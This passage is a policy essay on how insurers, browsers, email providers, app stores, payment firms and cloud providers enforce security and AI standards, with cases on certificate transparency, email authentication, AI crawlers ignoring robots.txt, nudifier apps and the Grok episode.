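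Many insurers have begun by limiting their cover for AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from the technology. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, that applies to almost any use of AI.

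Other insurers sell cover to companies that agree to have their AI systems checked. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before covering losses from its mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. If large customers insist that their suppliers have such cover, a voluntary standard could become a condition of doing business.

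Insurers know much less about AI accidents than about house fires, so they may demand the wrong precautions or charge too much. They also rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Excluding such losses from coverage protects insurers but doesn't prevent the accident. It leaves the loss with the developer or the business that used its model, and with the victims if neither can pay.

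A legislature could require frontier developers to carry insurance, as most US states do for drivers. In the example of the $1 billion accident, if the 1% risk is annual, full cover would cost at least $10 million a year without the precaution, so the company would save money by spending $2 million on the precaution. But insurers may be unwilling to write a policy that large, and a developer that ignores every other rule would ignore this one too, unless someone it depends on asked for proof of cover.

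## Can gatekeepers impose a standard on the unwilling?

A browser or an email provider can act against an outsider just by refusing service, whereas a court has to find the outsider first. Some internet security standards have relied on goodwill and others on refusal of service, and researchers have measured the results of both.

### Two standards that relied on goodwill

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, which the sender can forge. An attacker who sends thousands of requests under a victim's address can make other computers flood the victim with replies. A network operator can prevent this by blocking outgoing packets whose addresses don't belong to its network. But as *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) explains, the operator pays for the filter while the rest of the internet gets the benefit.

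For *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues used volunteers' computers to test whether networks let forged packets out. In the year to August 2019, about a quarter of the networks did so from at least one block of addresses. In the closest comparison with 2006, the share of address blocks that failed fell from 18% to 15%, but the share of networks with a failure rose from 20% to 31%. The volunteers were an uneven sample, but their tests show no general improvement in 13 years. *Source Address Validation* (2023) still described adoption as low.

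Pledging to block forged packets made no visible difference to whether networks did so. By 2019, 159 organisations had publicly committed to this filtering through MANRS, an industry initiative on network security. In tests from behind ordinary routers, forged packets got out of 25% of members' networks and 22% of all networks. Only 11% of members' networks failed in tests made without such a router, but members probably ran many of those tests themselves, because MANRS asks for a test result when they join.

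Two-thirds of networks also failed to block incoming packets falsely marked as coming from inside, although that filter protects the network that installs it. Cost therefore does not fully explain the lack of filtering. Some operators may not have known or cared enough to act.

Publicity helped a little. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private warnings about outgoing packets, with no measurable effect. When they began naming failing networks on operators' mailing lists, repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Training courses in Brazil may explain some of the increase, and the team still found nearly 13 times as many unrepaired address blocks as repaired ones. They concluded that the rest would probably be repaired only if equipment makers switched filtering on by default.

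Browser makers supported Do Not Track, a setting that let users ask websites not to track them, but they did not use their power to refuse service to websites that ignored the request. Those websites still loaded normally and could keep earning money from tracking. Firefox added the setting in January 2011 and Chrome followed in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The web standards body W3C closed its working group in January 2019, and W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* explains that too few companies had adopted the practices or planned to.

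Firefox has replaced Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control, which has "much needed legal footing", according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). The technology is nearly the same, but websites face a higher *k* because California requires businesses to treat the new signal as a valid request not to sell a user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included a charge of ignoring it.

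### Browsers that reject unlogged certificates

A certificate is a website's digital proof of identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and most authorities can issue one for any site. In 2011 an authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, describe a system for exposing such certificates:

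1. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, which are designed so that nobody can secretly delete an entry.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The website sends its certificate and the receipts to the visitor's browser.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if the receipts are missing.
5. Site owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) report in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* that Google announced in October 2016 that Chrome would require certificates to be logged a year later, but certificate authorities' use of the logs stayed relatively weak. Google moved the deadline to April 2018, and logging jumped in the last few weeks before it. Five authorities issued 99% of certificates that April, so a handful of companies could handle logging for millions of websites.

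By early September, Chrome required logging for 43% of its secure connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Most of the researchers who reported this worked for Google, but Scheitle and colleagues found the same jump in the public logs. A high compliance rate is usually weak evidence that a rule had an effect, but the timing makes it much stronger here, because certificate authorities had already had years to log voluntarily.

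Users clicked through 49% of Chrome's warnings about unlogged certificates, compared with 28% of all bypassable certificate warnings, and a few got around the rule by switching browsers. Firefox did not require logging on desktop computers until February 2025 (Keeler, 2025). But few websites would want a certificate that set off a warning in Chrome, so one popular browser was enough to change what certificate authorities sold. Chrome's rule doesn't cover private authorities that an organisation installs on its own computers, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*.

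### Email providers that reject unauthenticated mail

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. To prevent this, the owner of a domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and a key for checking signatures. The receiving provider then checks each message against these records.

In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching users fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's rules cover anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe.

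A shop can't ask all its customers to leave Gmail, so it has to meet Gmail's rules even if it never agreed to them. Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells email authentication, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024.

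These figures measure compliance and are weak evidence about fraud, because a fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it. Authentication mainly makes a real bank harder to impersonate, and it lets Gmail block a bad domain without blocking the legitimate senders it imitates.

### Does a security certificate prevent insurance claims?

Customers can also be gatekeepers if they refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and presented this as proof that the scheme improves security.

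Certified organisations' lower rate of insurance claims may largely be a selection effect. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), published by the government, asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each protection anyway. Average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Pye Tait warned that these organisations may already have been more inclined towards security and may have overestimated what they would have done. An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, which accounts for differences in cover but not for differences in how careful the organisations were.

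Suppose that firms with the protections make 0.8 claims a year per 100 firms, firms without them make 10, and all certified firms but no others have them. Certified firms then make 92% fewer claims than uncertified firms. But if 90 of every 100 certified firms would have had the protections anyway, those 100 firms would have made only about 1.7 claims a year without the scheme (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10). The certificate therefore prevents about 0.9 claims a year per 100 certified firms, a tenth of the 9.2-claim difference between certified and uncertified firms.

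The protections can therefore be very effective even if the certificate changes little. The certificate does seem to have changed some firms, though. One large company told Pye Tait that the scheme had alerted it to 500 to 600 ageing machines that nobody would otherwise have been watching.

The best evidence would come from firms that sought a certificate only because a customer demanded one. Such firms probably exist, since a third of the contracts that certificate holders had signed in the previous year required it. But most of the economy faces no such demand. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

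### What gives a gatekeeper its power

Let *V* be what an outsider earns from an activity, and *s* the share of those earnings that depends on gatekeepers willing to enforce a standard. If *d* is the chance that they detect a breach, and *r* is the share of the lost earnings that the outsider wins back by another route, the expected penalty is

*k* = *d* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *V*.

With *d* at 90%, *s* at 80% and *r* at 10%, an outsider expects to lose about 65% of its earnings. If detection (*d*) falls to 50% and the outsider can win back 75% of what it loses (*r*), the expected loss drops to 10%. Because the factors multiply, one weak factor can make the expected loss small even when the others are strong.

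Gatekeepers therefore need to be few enough to cover most of the market, and they need cheap detection, a motive to act and no easy way round them. The AI cases meet these conditions less well than certificates and email do:

| Case | Main gatekeepers | Detection | Motive to act | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A few browsers | Automatic | Safer users | Another browser |
| Bulk email | A few email providers | Automatic | Less spam | A new domain |
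| AI crawlers | Large website-protection firms | Harder if the bot is disguised | Website owners want it | Posing as a human visitor |
| Nudifiers | App stores, payment firms and hosts | Partial, because apps can hide their purpose | Reputation and law, against lost fees | A new name, or cryptocurrency |
| Misuse of cloud computing | A few large cloud providers | Identity is easier to check than purpose | Law, against lost sales | A smaller provider, or private hardware |

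### AI crawlers: from asking to blocking

AI developers use automated programs called crawlers to collect text and images from websites. A site owner can list the pages that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but the file does not block anything.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested four versions of robots.txt on a busy university website for two weeks each. Bots complied less when the rules were stricter. Averaged across types of bot, compliance was 62% when the file specified a 30-second wait between visits, 31% when it limited most bots to one part of the site, and 26% when it banned most bots completely. Even the 62% overstates the file's effect, because many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between visits before the rule was introduced.

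OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had all promised to obey such files, and their main crawlers complied fully with the complete ban. Apple had made the same promise, but its crawler's compliance was only 4%, close to the 3% for ByteDance's crawler, which was covered by no such promise. Some failures may come from other bots using these crawlers' names, because a bot can call itself anything. The test covered only one site and could not score scrapers that hid their identity, so it probably makes the worst actors look better than they are.

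Cloudflare can block crawlers as well as ask them to stay away, because traffic to roughly a fifth of all websites passes through its network. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It checks how a visitor behaves as well as the name it gives, so a false name isn't always enough to get through. A month later Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser to get around such blocks. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, the blocks made Perplexity put effort into hiding its crawler but didn't make it comply.

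Some crawlers are too important to block. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for its search results and for the AI summaries above them, so a site that blocked it would have disappeared from Google Search. Cloudflare also lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training in robots.txt, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes. But if owners can't risk blocking a crawler, they have to rely on its operator's goodwill to follow those preferences.

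### Nudifiers and the Grok episode

Payment companies have forced at least one large host to change its rules. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, hosted thousands of small add-ons that let users generate pictures of particular real people. In May 2025, it banned them all under this pressure, but its card processor dropped it that month anyway. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the add-ons on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. Copying an add-on takes almost no money or effort, so *r* was high.

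App stores have removed nudifiers too, though often only after someone complained. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of them in both Apple's and Google's stores. The companies then removed many of the apps, although their rules already banned such content.

Grok posed a harder test the same month, when three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores as sexual images made by Grok users spread across X. Both apps stayed in the stores. X first limited image generation on the network to paying users, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, so it is impossible to say how much the threat of removal contributed.

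The app stores seem to have a weaker motive to act against large outsiders than small ones. Few people notice when an obscure nudifier disappears, but removing X would have angered millions of users and a powerful owner. National governments had less to lose by acting, and X wanted to keep its users in their countries. Legal pressure could give the stores a stronger motive, which may be why the European Commission questioned them on the day its nudifier ban began.

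### Cloud providers and private hardware

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the world's cloud computing, so checks on their customers could reach many AI developers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025.

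A cloud provider may not know what its customer is computing, and a customer with something to hide could use a front company or a smaller provider abroad.

Identity checks also fail when someone steals a real customer's account. In a case made public in January 2025, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud. The group bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft seized a website the group relied on and cancelled the keys, which it could do because the model was running on its own computers.

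Once someone has downloaded a model to a private computer, no provider can cancel their access, so *s* is close to zero. A host can refuse to distribute the model, but users need only one other source.

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many people who want the strongest hacking model available will have to rent hardware from a cloud provider, which could still refuse them. But many image models run on an ordinary gaming computer. So private hardware is a bigger gap for sexual deepfakes than for the most advanced cyberattacks, at least until smaller models catch up.

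Gatekeepers can still act when someone tries to share what an AI system has made. Since May 2026, US law has required online platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This doesn't help someone whose blackmailer sends a fake photo directly to their family.

### Who holds the gatekeepers to account?

A company that can cut off nudifiers can also cut off lawful businesses it dislikes or considers risky. In July 2025, after a campaign group pressured payment companies, the game shop Steam removed some sexual games, and its smaller rival itch.io hid all its adult games from search. Some creators who had broken no law lost sales without a hearing. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and that it required merchants only to keep unlawful content off their sites. The creators could not easily tell which company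 had made the decision or how to appeal.

Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Chrome at first required every certificate to have receipts from at least one log run by Google and one run by another operator. Requiring two operators made cheating harder, but requiring a Google log made every certificate authority depend on Google, the biggest gatekeeper. In 2022, Google dropped the requirement that one of the logs be its own. Cloudflare has been developing a system that charges AI companies for access to the sites it protects, so it may profit from the blocks it sets up.

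A gatekeeper that does nothing also makes a choice, though, and people shown in deepfakes have no more say in it than game creators had in the choice that affected them. Leaving every decision to governments would not remove the danger either, because a government that can order an app store to delete a nudifier may also order it to delete an opposition party's app.

The risk of abuse is smallest when a standard is narrow and easy to check. Anyone can see whether a certificate has the required receipts, so it would be hard for Google to secretly favour particular companies. Deciding whether an image editor is mainly a tool for sexual deepfakes takes judgement, and people who lose their business because of that judgement should be able to challenge it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms, including large app stores, to give reasons for removals and let users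 appeal, but it doesn't cover payment companies.

Appeals take time, and a nudifier that stayed online during an appeal could harm many more people. A law could let gatekeepers suspend a suspected nudifier immediately, but require them to give a reason and offer an independent review within days.
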